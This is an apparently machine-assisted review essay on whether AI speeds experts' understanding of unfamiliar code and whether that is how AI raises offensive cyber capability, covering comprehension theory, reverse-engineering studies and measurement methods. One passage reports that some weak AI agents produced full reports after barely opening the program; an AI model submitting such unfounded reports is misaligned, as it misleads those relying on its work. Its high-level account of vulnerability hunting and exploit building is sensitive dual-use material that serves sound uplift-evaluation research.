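# Measuring how much AI speeds up experts' understanding of unfamiliar code, and whether that is how it strengthens attackers

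## The question and the ideas behind it

Program comprehension is the work of finding out what a program does and how its parts produce that behaviour. Developers do it before they change old code, and security analysts do it before they can judge whether a program is safe. The term also refers to the research field that has studied how people do this work since the 1970s. Researchers have recently begun to test whether large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text and code, can take over some of it.

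The first question is how much AI models shorten the time experts need to understand complex code that somebody else wrote. The second is whether this help is the main way AI raises offensive capability, meaning the ability to break into or damage other people's systems, or whether AI systems that carry out the whole attack themselves matter more. The answer to the first doesn't settle the second. Experts might understand code twice as fast but attack no better, because something else was limiting them. Or AI might do little for experts' understanding while an unattended system finds and exploits flaws that no person has looked at.

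### The basic terms

Suppose a small company still relies on an old file-sharing program. Nobody on the team wrote it, the supplier has closed, and only the finished program survives, in the form a computer runs. An analyst has to say whether it is safe to keep. The program is unfamiliar code to her because she did not write it and has not worked on it before. She also lacks the source code, the text that programmers write, so her task is reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the finished product. *SoK* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 62 papers and projects that apply language models to reverse engineering, traces the term to the middle of the twentieth century, when military and industrial engineers took captured equipment apart.

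Her main tool is a decompiler, which turns the compiled program back into approximate, readable source code. The original programmers' names for things have usually gone, and the decompiler replaces them with placeholders like "var1" and "var2". Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* that she also lacks access to the people who wrote the program and their internal documents, which an ordinary developer would have. Some programmers also deliberately scramble their programs to keep analysts from understanding them. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines.

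After some days the analyst notices that a shared folder stays readable after its owner stops sharing it. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, in this case one that fetches a file from such a folder. She can find the flaw without building an exploit, and the company may well not need her to build one.

Suppose the company has ten analysts and gives five of them, chosen at random, an AI model to question as they work. Uplift is the change that access to AI causes in what people achieve, and the company can estimate it by comparing the two groups. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement. Organisations also define uplift differently, so readers need to check which meaning a figure uses. According to *Principles and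 Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute means the harm that bad actors could do with it. OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one model version and the next, which doesn't involve human performance.

### How people read code

*Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) traces the history of the classic accounts of program comprehension, which date from around 1980. In 1979 Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer described what researchers now call bottom-up comprehension. A reader recognises what a small group of statements does, remembers the group as a single chunk, and combines chunks into larger ones until the whole program makes sense. The analyst would be working bottom-up if she read one routine line by line, saw that it adds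 up the contents of a file, noticed that the program runs it after every transfer, and concluded that it checks whether files arrive intact.

Ruven Brooks proposed the opposite, top-down account in an essay of 1978 and a fuller paper of 1983. In his account, a reader starts with a guess based on knowledge of the subject. An analyst might guess, for example, that a file-sharing program must have a list of users, a way to log in and something that moves files. She then looks for code that does each of these and corrects her guess as she goes. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) quotes Brooks's phrase for this process, "the successive top-down refinement of hypotheses".

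Readers connect a guess to the code through a beacon, Brooks's name for a familiar pattern that signals what a stretch of code is probably for. In an example from Votipka and colleagues, a security analyst who sees a request for a secure random number near several bit-shift operations will suspect encryption without reading the whole routine. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) distinguishes between beacons that prompt a new guess and beacons that confirm one the reader already holds. Mainly experts use beacons. Wyrich describes a pair of experiments in which they mainly helped experienced programmers, and a later study, partly based on eye-tracking, in which experts relied on them and novices did not.

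Researchers generally no longer think that people read code in only one direction. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995) compared six models of how people understand code in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, and went on to merge the main ideas into one model. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes developers as switching strategies depending on the task and context, and adds that the old theories are hard to turn into predictions of what a given person will do.

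The evidence on how experts read unfamiliar code is mixed. Nancy Pennington's experiments in the 1980s suggested that even experts first work out the order in which things happen and only later what the program is for. Jürgen Koenemann and Scott Robertson found that programmers mostly read top-down, starting from guesses about what the code does, and turned to the individual lines when a guess failed or they had none. A later experiment with eight industrial developers may reconcile these findings, because the preferred approach depended on how well the developer knew the program's subject. An expert who knows file sharing, for example, can start from guesses even if every line is new to her. *GazePrinter* (2026) also links top-down reading to prior knowledge of some kind.

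These accounts also suggest where a language model might save an expert time. Compiling a program removes many of its beacons, and a model can restore one by proposing a sensible name for a nameless routine. The analyst can then skip the slow route if the name is right, but a wrong name gives her a false hypothesis that looks like evidence, and she may lose an hour pursuing it.

### How much of the job is understanding

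Papers in the field often open by saying that developers spend much of their working time understanding code. Wyrich and colleagues report estimates of 30 to 70%. The range is wide because the estimates come from very different sources, some of them weak.

Much of the lower half comes from multiplying two estimates. Minelli, Mocci and colleagues, who call the claim an "urban legend", show the calculation in *Quantifying Program Comprehension with Interaction Data*. One old estimate is that understanding takes more than half of the time spent on maintenance, and another is that maintenance makes up 55 to 95% of a system's total cost. Multiplying them gives roughly 30 to 50%, although one is a share of time and the other a share of money. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, describe the evidence behind the early time estimates as anecdotal.

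The 70% comes from a later and larger dataset of Minelli's, which logs mouse and keyboard use by 18 developers. Xia and colleagues point out that only seven of them were professionals, and that three PhD students supplied more than 85% of the data. Researchers using such logs must also decide how to classify time with no recorded activity. In their earlier study, Minelli and colleagues counted this time as understanding and removed only pauses longer than ten minutes, so shorter pauses counted even if the developer was thinking about something else.

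Xia and colleagues' own estimate is the best of these. They followed 78 professionals on seven projects at two Chinese companies for 3,148 working hours, tracking web browsers and document editors as well as programming tools, and found that about 58% of the time went to understanding code. Senior developers spent a smaller share than junior ones. However, the method infers from on-screen activity when a developer is trying to understand code. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019), which describes hard data on the question as scarce, found a median of 50% over 34 changes to programs, with wide variation between changes. Xia and colleagues also cite a figure of 35%, from an experiment by Amy Ko and colleagues with ten participants, as time spent understanding, but Minelli and colleagues cite the same figure as time spent navigating.

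The share limits how much time faster understanding can save on the whole job. If understanding takes a share *s* of the time and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the job takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its former time. Doubling the speed of understanding saves 15% of the total when *s* is 0.3 and 35% when *s* is 0.7. Even instant understanding would make the job only about 1.4 times faster when *s* is 0.3 and 3.3 times faster when it is 0.7. These shares are all for developers. Understanding is nearly the whole job for the analyst with the file-sharing program, and an attacker's share could be different from either.

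### Three meanings of "understanding"

Wyrich's definition of source code comprehension includes both a person's deliberate effort to work out what code means and how far that effort succeeds. The meaning of code includes what it does, what it should do, and what its author intended. Vulnerabilities arise from differences between what code does and what it should do, so an analyst looking for them needs to understand both.

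The definition fits what a person understands unaided, which is what the analyst could still explain without the AI. Familiarity with the code makes a large difference to this understanding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants spotted 88.5% of planted changes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with a language model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

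A person working with an assistant, an AI model that answers questions while the person does the analysis, may be able to explain much more than that. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of understanding in 48 reverse engineers. The person may not retain that understanding afterwards, and the task may not require it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that developers with a coding assistant did better on their tasks without understanding the code better. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accept working code before anyone can explain it, and calls the result "comprehension debt". When such code breaks, some of these teams hand the diagnosis back to the AI.

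At that point the person doesn't need to understand anything. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. Saying that an agent "understands" a program here means only that its report contains correct statements about the program. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs and graded their reports against the same seven-point lists that Basque and colleagues had used for people. For three of the models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, the researchers could rule out that they scored more than one point below the ten best humans on each program. These agents took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

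The other six models did less well, and some weak ones produced a full report after barely opening the program. For the human comparison, Doria and colleagues picked the ten best of Basque's 48 participants, each of whom had a language model's help on one of the two programs. Some of the ten may have had that help in the work being compared, so the comparison cannot show how far agents are ahead of or behind unaided experts.

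Hu and colleagues found a similar split in the research. Some projects use language models to make code clearer to human analysts and succeed if the analysts understand more. Others automate the analysis and succeed if it becomes faster or more accurate. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Answering the question about experts' time requires comparing what a person understands with and without an assistant, while answering the question about offensive capability also requires accounting for agents.

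### Why measure a precursor

An attack that AI made possible becomes visible only after someone has carried it out, and perhaps not even then, so it makes sense to measure something that comes earlier. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) borrow the idea of a precursory capability from the analysis of nuclear accidents. A precursory capability is a simpler skill that a more dangerous one depends on. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which in turn requires steady hands and some knowledge of how locks work. Someone who watches those skills develop has time to prepare before the theft.

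Program comprehension looks like a skill of this sort. Basque and colleagues argue that people must know what a program is meant to do before they can find what it does unintentionally. If AI made experts much quicker at understanding programs, the change might show up in an experiment well before it showed up in attacks.

However, understanding code is a general skill that helps the developer who repairs a program as much as the attacker who abuses it, so a rise in it is weak evidence of which side gains. Attackers can also sometimes do without it. Testers have long found flaws by feeding programs masses of random input and waiting for a crash, which takes little understanding of the code. And once an AI agent does the analysis, attacks can improve while the attacker's own understanding stays the same. A study of human experts could then find no gain in understanding even though AI had strengthened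 attackers.

A measure of understanding works as an early warning only if researchers can tie it to success in attacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats this as a question of construct validity, meaning whether a score captures the ability people care about or only a narrow stand-in that is easy to mark. Researchers need a trial in which access to AI raises both understanding and success, and in which the gain in success depends on the gain in understanding. Showing that people who understand a program better also attack it more successfully would not be enough. Skilled people tend to be good at both, so that pattern would appear even if the extra understanding from AI did nothing to help an attack.

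## What security experts do when they meet unfamiliar code

The figures for developers do not show how much of an attacker's time goes to understanding code. Researchers have interviewed, watched and recorded people who analyse or attack other people's programs. They know fairly well at which points in the work these people try to understand the code, but much less about how long it takes. The people studied were security professionals, software testers, students and hobbyists, not criminals.

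### Where understanding comes in the search for flaws

Votipka's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), describes interviews that he and his colleagues held in 2017 and first published in 2018. They spoke to 15 hackers, who look for flaws in released software, often for a reward from its maker, and 10 testers, who check software before its release. They asked each person to break the work down into steps, and the two groups described much the same process.

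The process starts with information gathering, in which people collect background on the program, such as its age and earlier flaws, before reading any code. In the program understanding stage, they work out how the program operates and how its parts interact. They then identify the attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider can influence the program, and explore how it reacts to different inputs. They repeat these last three stages until they recognise a vulnerability. Finally, they report it to the developers. Nosco, Marrero and colleagues later built on these stages for an experiment with US military hackers, described in *The Industrial Age of Hacking*.

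Understanding is therefore an early stage that people keep returning to. The analyst with the old file-sharing program might learn how its folders work, see what an outsider can change about them, try it, and learn something new about the folders from the result. Eleven of the 15 hackers and six of the ten testers described learning about a program from its behaviour this way. This makes the stage hard to time, because a minute spent trying an input can count as both exploration and understanding.

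Experts can also get by with studying less of the code. Seven testers asked the developers how the program worked, which none of the hackers did. Four hackers said they sometimes start by spotting code of a kind known to be risky, then work backwards to see whether an outsider could reach it. They still have to understand the path to that code, but they can ignore much of the rest of the program.

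### How experts work out an unfamiliar program

Votipka and colleagues observed 16 reverse engineers, all with at least three years' experience. Each chose a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis with the same tools while an interviewer asked questions. Three used a practice puzzle instead because their real work was confidential. Eleven of the 16 mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malicious software and one did both, but they generally followed the same process, which the researchers divided into three phases.

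In the overview, the analyst forms a rough idea of what the program does and where its interesting parts are, mostly from information her tools can list quickly and perhaps from running the program. In sub-component scanning, she skims the promising parts for familiar patterns and forms specific questions or guesses. In focused experimentation, she tests these, usually by running the program under conditions she has chosen. She then returns to scanning with better questions, and repeats these two phases until she has what she needs. Nine participants also read code line by line, but only when it was short and simple or when the program was hard to run. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines this way.

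Experience helps experts in a different way in each phase. In the overview, it mostly tells them what to look at first, and those who have seen nothing similar use simple rules of thumb. In scanning, it is the source of their guesses, and 15 of the 16 participants recognised a likely function or flaw because it resembled something they had seen before. In experimentation, it helps them decide whether running the program or reading it will answer a question with less effort. It can also let them end an experiment early. One participant was reading a routine in a card-game puzzle line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, guessed that it was handling a deck of cards, and stopped reading.

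Much of this matches ordinary program comprehension, including the use of guesses and beacons. Reverse engineers use a wider range of beacons, including traces of how the compiler arranged the code, to make up for the missing names. Some also compared the program's output with that of another program they believed did the same job, which Votipka and colleagues describe as unique to reverse engineering. The main difference is the overview. A developer usually knows roughly where to look from a bug report or feature request, so experiments on developers may show little about how much AI helps with finding one's way around a program at the start, which could be a large part of the benefit for a reverse engineer.

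Participants were repeating work whose outcome they already knew, so they probably left out some wrong turns, although the interviewer encouraged them to include these. The original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks, but the interviews averaged 70 minutes, so the study does not report how long each phase took.

### What makes an expert faster

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, recorded how long people spent examining code. They built a website that displayed a program's low-level instructions but kept only one small block readable at a time, which let them log what each person was looking at. They recruited students and members of leading teams in capture-the-flag contests, which consist of constructed security puzzles. The 72 people who finished both test programs produced 272 hours of data.

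The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average for the two programs together, and the 39 novices took 340. This comparison is partly circular because Mantovani and colleagues used speed to define expertise. They took the time of the slowest person who reported reverse engineering often, 172 minutes, and counted everyone faster as an expert. The participants' own reports of how often they reverse engineer are better evidence because they don't depend on the result. Average times fell from 301 minutes among those who did it least to 86 among those who did it often and 40 among the three who did it most.

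Experts also looked at less code than novices. The typical expert never opened 24 of the 155 blocks in the two programs, while the typical novice skipped six. Experts dismissed 22% of the blocks after a single look of under two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. Mantovani and colleagues consider this ability to ignore irrelevant code one of the essential differences between the groups.

The timings for the second program suggest that skipping irrelevant routines explains only a small part of the gap in speed between experts and novices. The median times for its routines add up to 57 minutes for experts and 210 for novices. The five routines that had nothing to do with the solution account for only about 13 minutes of that 153-minute difference. Most of the novices' extra time went to routines that both groups needed, although even these contained some code that nobody had to read. An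 assistant that only told these experts which routines to ignore would have saved them about five of their 57 minutes. To save much more, it would have to help them with the code they needed to understand.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether experts start with an overview. All 16 of Votipka's reverse engineers looked for a high-level view of the program first, though five said that they sometimes skip this step. Earlier studies of source code had found that readers typically see 70% of the code in the first 30% of their time. Only 36% of Mantovani's experts did this, and the five fastest made no initial survey. One reason may be that the programs were tiny, at 146 and 207 lines of source code, so the experts had less need for an overview. The experiment also blurred everything except one block, which made skimming slow. And counting the blocks seen would miss much of the overview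 that Votipka describes, which involves lists and test runs rather than code.

The website in Mantovani's study had no decompiler and no way to run the program, so the experts worked without tools they would normally use. The results are therefore better evidence of how people read low-level code than of how experts work day to day.

### Understanding for the sake of an attack

An attacker may want one particular thing from a program, such as a way past its licence check. In *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017) studied professionals with this kind of specific goal. Three companies had paid penetration testers, who attack products with the owner's permission, to break into a media player, a licence manager and a one-time password system. The programs ranged from about 6,500 to 338,000 lines, and the companies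 had added protections to slow down reverse engineering and tampering.

The researchers had only the three written reports to work from. Seven researchers independently labelled what the testers were doing in the relevant passages, making 459 annotations in total. They then agreed on a common set of concepts. The testers' main activities were understanding the program, building an attack, choosing and adapting tools, and defeating or working around the protections.

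The testers tried to understand the program so that they could find the part containing the protected asset and ignore the rest. They kept estimating how much effort each route would take and dropped those that would take too much. They preferred to learn just enough to get around a protection rather than undo it completely. An attacker with a specific goal may therefore need far less understanding than someone who has to explain the whole program. A test that awards points for describing every part of a program would count knowledge that such an attacker doesn't need.

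The testers also reported being slowed down by the limits of their tools and by trouble with the devices on which the programs had to run. When an attempt failed, the reason often helped them make their next guess about how a protection worked.

The reports never gave the share of time spent on each activity. *Understanding the behaviour of hackers while performing attack tasks* (2018), a longer account by Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, explains that the testers worked full-time on each program for up to 30 days. The researchers' template asked for the time shares, but none of the teams filled them in, and the security companies would not allow screen recording.

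The annotation counts also don't show what share of the month the testers spent on each activity, because they depend on how much the testers wrote and how finely each researcher labelled it. The report on the smallest program accounts for 279 of the 459 annotations. In the report on the licence manager, one researcher marked six passages and another marked 20.

The longer account adds a public contest with eight small protected programs. One amateur broke five of them, and nobody broke the other three. He tried many manual approaches to keep his effort down, while the professionals aimed for automated attacks that they could repeat. Two such attackers could easily spend different shares of their time on understanding, even with the same program. The study covered three professional teams and one amateur, and Ceccato and colleagues describe the general validity of their findings as quite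 limited.

### How much of the time goes to understanding

Such figures are scarce because they are hard to collect. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *reAnalyst* that interviews and written reports depend on what people remember and are willing to disclose. Screen recordings avoid this problem, but someone has to interpret them. When Zhang and colleagues labelled recordings by hand, each minute of reverse engineering took a researcher more than a minute to label, and several specialists had to label the same material to make the results reliable. Their software automates part of this work by recognising which routine is on the screen, but it can't detect whether the person looking at the routine understands it.

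The studies with good timings mostly set tasks that consist almost entirely of understanding code. Mantovani's participants had to work out what input would make a program print a success message. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) collected snapshots of more than 300 successful attempts to decompile a program perfectly by hand. Such data can show how people understand a program, but not what share of an attack this takes, because the tasks don't include the rest of the attack.

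The closest thing to a timed attack is a set of YouTube videos of hackers solving puzzles they had not seen before. *Watching over the shoulder of a professional* (Ford, Soneji and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35.6 hours of these videos, which follow 11 hackers from first look to working exploit. The study focused on mistakes, which took up 40% of the time on average. Errors in handling the program's memory while building the exploit accounted for 24% of the total.

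Because 24% of these hackers' time went to one kind of trouble with building exploits, understanding the code took at most about three quarters of it. Even instant understanding would therefore have made them no more than about four times faster. The real limit is probably lower, because building an exploit takes time even without mistakes. But this estimate is rough, since understanding and building overlap: some errors about a program's memory are arguably failures to understand the program.

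The sample also limits what one can conclude. Ford and colleagues included only videos with at least one mistake, which raises the share of time lost to mistakes. The puzzles ranged from beginner to intermediate, and 13 of the 31 came with source code, which makes them easier to understand than most finished programs.

Some attacks may involve almost no work to understand unfamiliar code. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed 12 professionals who attack customers' systems and concluded that reverse engineering is not representative of their work. When they test a company's internal network, for example, they rely mainly on known vulnerabilities, wrong settings and weak access control, none of which requires understanding an unfamiliar program. But reverse engineering is common in tests of industrial control systems, which often use proprietary protocols.

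Happe and Cito recruited people who work directly with customer systems, mostly websites and networks, so their participants probably didn't include specialists in reverse engineering. They also cite earlier analyses suggesting that ransomware gangs and similar groups do only part of what red teams do. A red team is a group hired to imitate a real attacker in secret, typically for 30 days or more. If those analyses are right, many criminal attacks involve little understanding of unfamiliar code, and a large gain in experts' understanding would barely affect them. The gain would matter most for attackers who look for new flaws in software that few people have examined.

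### Whether understanding is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that limits how quickly or how often the whole job succeeds. A step can come early in every job without being a bottleneck. For example, pilots go through a checklist before each flight, but finishing it faster would seldom make the flight arrive sooner.

Some evidence suggests that understanding code is a bottleneck in the search for new flaws. Votipka calls reverse engineering an essential and time-consuming part of this work, and his participants' jobs had taken up to several weeks. Companies also pay for protections that make programs harder to understand, because they believe enough delay will make an attack unprofitable. The professional testers did give up approaches that looked too laborious, but they were working on programs deliberately made hard to read, so this finding may not hold for ordinary ones.

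Other evidence suggests that experts can also be limited by how much they know about vulnerabilities. One hacker whom Votipka interviewed spent a whole summer on a complex program and found nothing. He then read reports of flaws in similar programs, returned to the same one, and found a vulnerability after about a month. He had already studied the program for months, so he had probably lacked an idea of what kind of flaw to look for, rather than knowledge of the program. The comparison of hackers with testers fits this reading. The two groups followed a similar process and reported similar knowledge of the underlying systems, such as operating systems and networks. The most important difference was that the hackers had more experience of finding vulnerabilities.

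Attackers also have more work to do after they find a flaw. Votipka's stages end with a report to the developers, whereas an attacker needs a working exploit. Ford and colleagues note that hackers in those same interviews said building an exploit can take longer than anything else. If so, an assistant that halved the time needed to understand a program would not shorten an attacker's slowest step.

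These researchers set out to describe how experts work. Their descriptions cannot show what would happen if one step became faster, and none of the researchers ran a trial that could show it.

These studies also describe work without capable AI agents. The interviews with hackers and testers date from 2017, and the videos from 2014 to 2020. In 2022, Mantovani and colleagues wrote that automated systems were far from competing with expert reverse engineers, citing a 2016 contest in which the best such system finished last against human teams. The agents that Doria and colleagues tested came four years after that paper.

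Many of the habits in these studies, such as skimming, skipping blocks and giving up on laborious routes, save human attention. An agent that can read a whole small program in minutes needs them less. It may spend its time quite differently, so even a good estimate of how long people take to understand a program could not simply be applied to an attack by an agent.

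## How understanding of code is measured

Researchers cannot directly observe how well a person understands a program, so they set a task that should require understanding and record how well or how quickly people do it. They have not agreed on which task to use. Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found that each had its own design.

They also found that hardly any experimenters had defined what they were measuring. Understanding usually meant whatever the task recorded, such as the number of correct answers about a function or the time someone needed to find a bug. Such a measure is hard to criticise because there is nothing independent to compare it with, and two experiments on "comprehension" may have studied different things. A few researchers have compared the common measures, and Wyrich reports that they mostly found no correlation. A gain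 from AI on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a gain on another.

The table shows how many experiments used each of the most common tasks. Some experiments used several. The last column comes from *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), which extended the count to March 2026.

| Task | Experiments to 2019 | Experiments to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
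| Answer questions about the code | 33 | 37 |
| Predict the program's output | 26 | 30 |
| Summarise the code | 22 | 25 |
| Rate how easy the code is to understand | 10 | 13 |
| Find a bug | 7 | 9 |
| Recall the code from memory | 7 | 7 |
| Fix a bug | 3 | 4 |

Researchers can score the same task by correctness, time, self-ratings or bodily signals. Correctness was the most common measure, used in 70 of the 95 experiments. Every experiment before 2000 measured it, but only about two thirds of those from 2010 to 2019 did. The other three measures became more common over time. In the updated count, 80 experiments measured correctness, 50 measured time, 37 used self-ratings and 30 recorded bodily signals.

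### Correct answers and time

How much understanding a correct answer requires depends on the question. In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Feitelson (2021) sorts tasks by the level of understanding they need. Finding where a variable appears takes only reading. A person can predict a program's output by working through it one instruction at a time, without knowing what the program is for. Explaining the program's purpose or limitations requires understanding it as a whole.

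A test of shallow questions fails to measure understanding if people score well and still can't explain the program. Some questions can be answered without reading the code. Feitelson describes a multiple-choice test of how well people remembered a name, in which only one of the four options made sense as a name.

Time is a rough measure of effort. It doesn't capture whether the person reached the right conclusion, and it depends on when the researchers stop the clock. If they stop it when the person submits an answer, they also count the time spent writing. Hofmeister and colleagues avoided this by stopping the clock when participants declared that they had understood the code, and only then opening a window for the answer. When the clock stops matters more if participants have an AI model, which can write an answer in seconds. Researchers who time the whole task could mistake time saved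 on writing for faster understanding.

Time and mistakes can also point to different problems. Feitelson describes an experiment in which people took a little longer over loops that counted down, but made more mistakes on loops that started or ended at an unusual value. The experimenters suggested that time reflects how difficult the code is, while mistakes reflect how surprising it is. A reader who doesn't notice the unusual value has no reason to slow down, and an analyst who believes a wrong name suggested by an AI model could likewise be fast but mistaken.

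Arvan and colleagues compared these measures most directly. Five experienced software engineers ranked eight Java functions, each about 20 lines long, from easiest to hardest to understand. They did this in three rounds, reading each other's anonymous reasons in between. Then 44 students worked on the same functions, and the researchers checked which of 14 measures produced the ranking closest to the engineers'.

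The time students took to predict a function's output came closest, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The students' ratings of each function's difficulty had a correlation of only 0.50. Questions about the form of the code, such as whether a condition contains a certain name, had weak or negative correlations. With so few functions (eight), only the five best measures were statistically significant.

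This supports timing people's answers to questions about what code does, but only as a way to find out which code is hard. A trial of AI has to compare how well people understand the same code with and without help, and a different measure may be better for that. In the same experiment, students who considered themselves more experienced than their classmates gave more correct answers but were not consistently faster. Students also sped up during the session without becoming less accurate, so part of a gain in speed can come from getting used to the test.

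### Speed at the expense of understanding

Some researchers combine correctness and time in one number. An understanding score is the number of points a person earns for correct statements about how a program works, marked against a fixed list. Dividing it by the time spent gives an understanding rate:

understanding rate = understanding score ÷ minutes spent

Feitelson describes an earlier measure of the same kind, a correctness score divided by time, which can be read as the rate of answering correctly. People who are both quick and right score higher, but stopping early can also raise a person's score.

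In an invented example, two analysts study the old file-sharing program, and the company marks their reports against a list of ten points. The first analyst earns 6 points in 60 minutes, or 0.10 points a minute. The second stops after 30 minutes with 4 points, or about 0.13 points a minute, which makes him a third better by this measure. But the company needs to know that a folder stays readable after its owner stops sharing it, and only the first analyst worked long enough to find this out.

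She may not have been slower. The first points on such a list are often the easiest, such as what the program is for and what its main parts are. If she already had 5 points after 30 minutes, she was ahead of her colleague when he stopped, and her rate then fell because she went on to something harder.

In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) scored each participant by multiplying their share of correct answers by one minus the ratio of their time to the slowest participant's time. The slowest participant therefore scores zero, even with every answer right, and one extremely slow person would raise everyone else's score.

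Less time spent with AI counts as a speed-up only if people understand the code equally well. Researchers can compare how long people with and without AI take to reach the same level of understanding, or how much they understand after the same amount of time. The measure of understanding has to cover what the task requires, because two people can get the same score for knowing quite different things.

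Comparing times is harder when some people never reach the level. Many researchers count only the times of correct answers, which can hide a benefit. Suppose, in another invented example, that five of ten analysts succeed without AI, taking 40 minutes on average, and all ten succeed with it, averaging 50 minutes. AI has doubled the number who succeed but appears to have slowed them down, because the average now includes people who would otherwise have failed. Feitelson mentions a better option, which is to treat the time spent on a failed attempt as the minimum that person would have needed.

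### Written explanations

A written explanation can show whether someone knows what a program is for and how its parts work together, which short questions often miss. Explanations take more work to mark, and Feitelson recommends using a marking key, several judges and a rule for settling disagreements. In one of his examples, a program counted how often each word appeared in a text. Participants earned a third of the points each for writing that the program counted words, that it printed each different word, and that it printed the count beside the word.

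A key like this gives no credit for correct insights that its designers left out, or for anything a participant understood but didn't think to write down. Disagreement between markers is one sign of a problem with the scoring. In the experiment by Arvan and colleagues, two researchers independently graded each summary from 1 to 5. Although they had practised on a shared sample, their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then settled their differences by discussion.

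AI also makes understanding harder to measure, because an assistant can write a full and correct explanation that its user has barely read. Marks for that explanation show what the person and the model can produce together. To find out what the person understands, researchers have to ask questions after taking away the assistant, and perhaps the code too. If participants hand in excellent reports but can't answer these questions, the marks for the reports measured the AI's work.

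### Finding planted changes

Looking for a planted bug is closer to what a vulnerability hunter does. Whether it takes understanding depends on the bug. People can find some technical errors by skimming, as Feitelson points out, but they need some idea of what a program should do to notice that it calls the wrong helper routine. He also distinguishes wrong code from missing code, which is harder to notice because the reader must already expect it to be there. The flaw in the file-sharing program is missing code, since the program never withdraws access to the folder.

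The test misses people who understand the program but don't recognise that kind of flaw. It can also reward guessing, because someone who marks every line as suspicious will find every planted bug. A study that reports only the bugs found, and not the false alarms, is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Experimenters sometimes give the answer away. In one program that Feitelson examined, the bug was a call to a routine that made a letter lower-case instead of the one that made it a capital. The program contained the correct routine but never called it, which was a hint.

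Wyrich and colleagues object to measuring comprehension with tasks such as fixing a bug or extending code, because these tasks also test problem-solving. They are also wary of recall tasks, because a person can recite code without understanding it, or understand it well without remembering the exact lines.

### Self-ratings

A rating shows how confident people feel or how hard the work seemed, so it can change even if their understanding doesn't. Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues demonstrated this with 43 students, who worked out what three Java functions returned for given inputs. Next to each function, the students saw a made-up score for how hard it was to understand. One group saw 4 out of 10 and the other saw 8 for the same code.

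Students who saw the low score rated the three functions' total difficulty at 15.4 out of 30, while those who saw the high score rated it at 20.8, a large effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. Both groups averaged 0.37 on the combined measure of correctness and time. The made-up score changed how hard the code seemed but had no detectable effect on how well the students understood it.

*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022) warns that even the description of a task can influence ratings, and recommends more objective measures for any study that doesn't need opinions. An AI model's confident explanation might influence people in a similar way, although the experiment did not test that. If a trial of AI finds better ratings but no change in people's accuracy or speed, it has probably measured how the tool makes them feel.

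### Eye movements and brain activity

Eye-tracking records where people look and for how long. Brain scans and scalp electrodes can show how hard they are working. These methods capture parts of the process that a final answer leaves out. In the first study to use a brain scanner for this purpose, people either worked out what code did or looked for syntax errors, which are places where code breaks the grammar of its programming language. Wyrich reports that understanding the code raised activity in regions linked to working memory, attention and language. A later study found less activity in the relevant regions when the code contained beacons.

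None of these signals shows whether the person is right. Someone may look at a line for a long time because it is important or because it is confusing. Low effort could mean that an assistant has made the code easier to understand, or that the person has accepted its answer without thinking. A signal fails as a measure if it differs between groups with equally good answers and nobody can say what the difference means.

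The methods also limit what researchers can test, since some experiments need code short enough to fit on one screen. *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), which combined eye-tracking with scalp electrodes, warns that its results may not apply to large programs. Wyrich considers this line of research promising, but adds that some researchers would see its reliable set-ups as a bigger achievement so far than its findings.

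### A test of AI-improved decompiler output

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) used several of these measures on the same people. It tested whether DIRTY, a 2022 machine-learning tool that suggests names and data types for the variables in decompiled code, helps people understand the program. Developers of such tools usually score them by how closely the suggestions match the original source code.

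The participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. Each saw four functions of up to 50 lines from open-source programs and answered two questions about each function. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either the ordinary output of Hex-Rays, a widely used decompiler, or the same output with DIRTY's suggestions.

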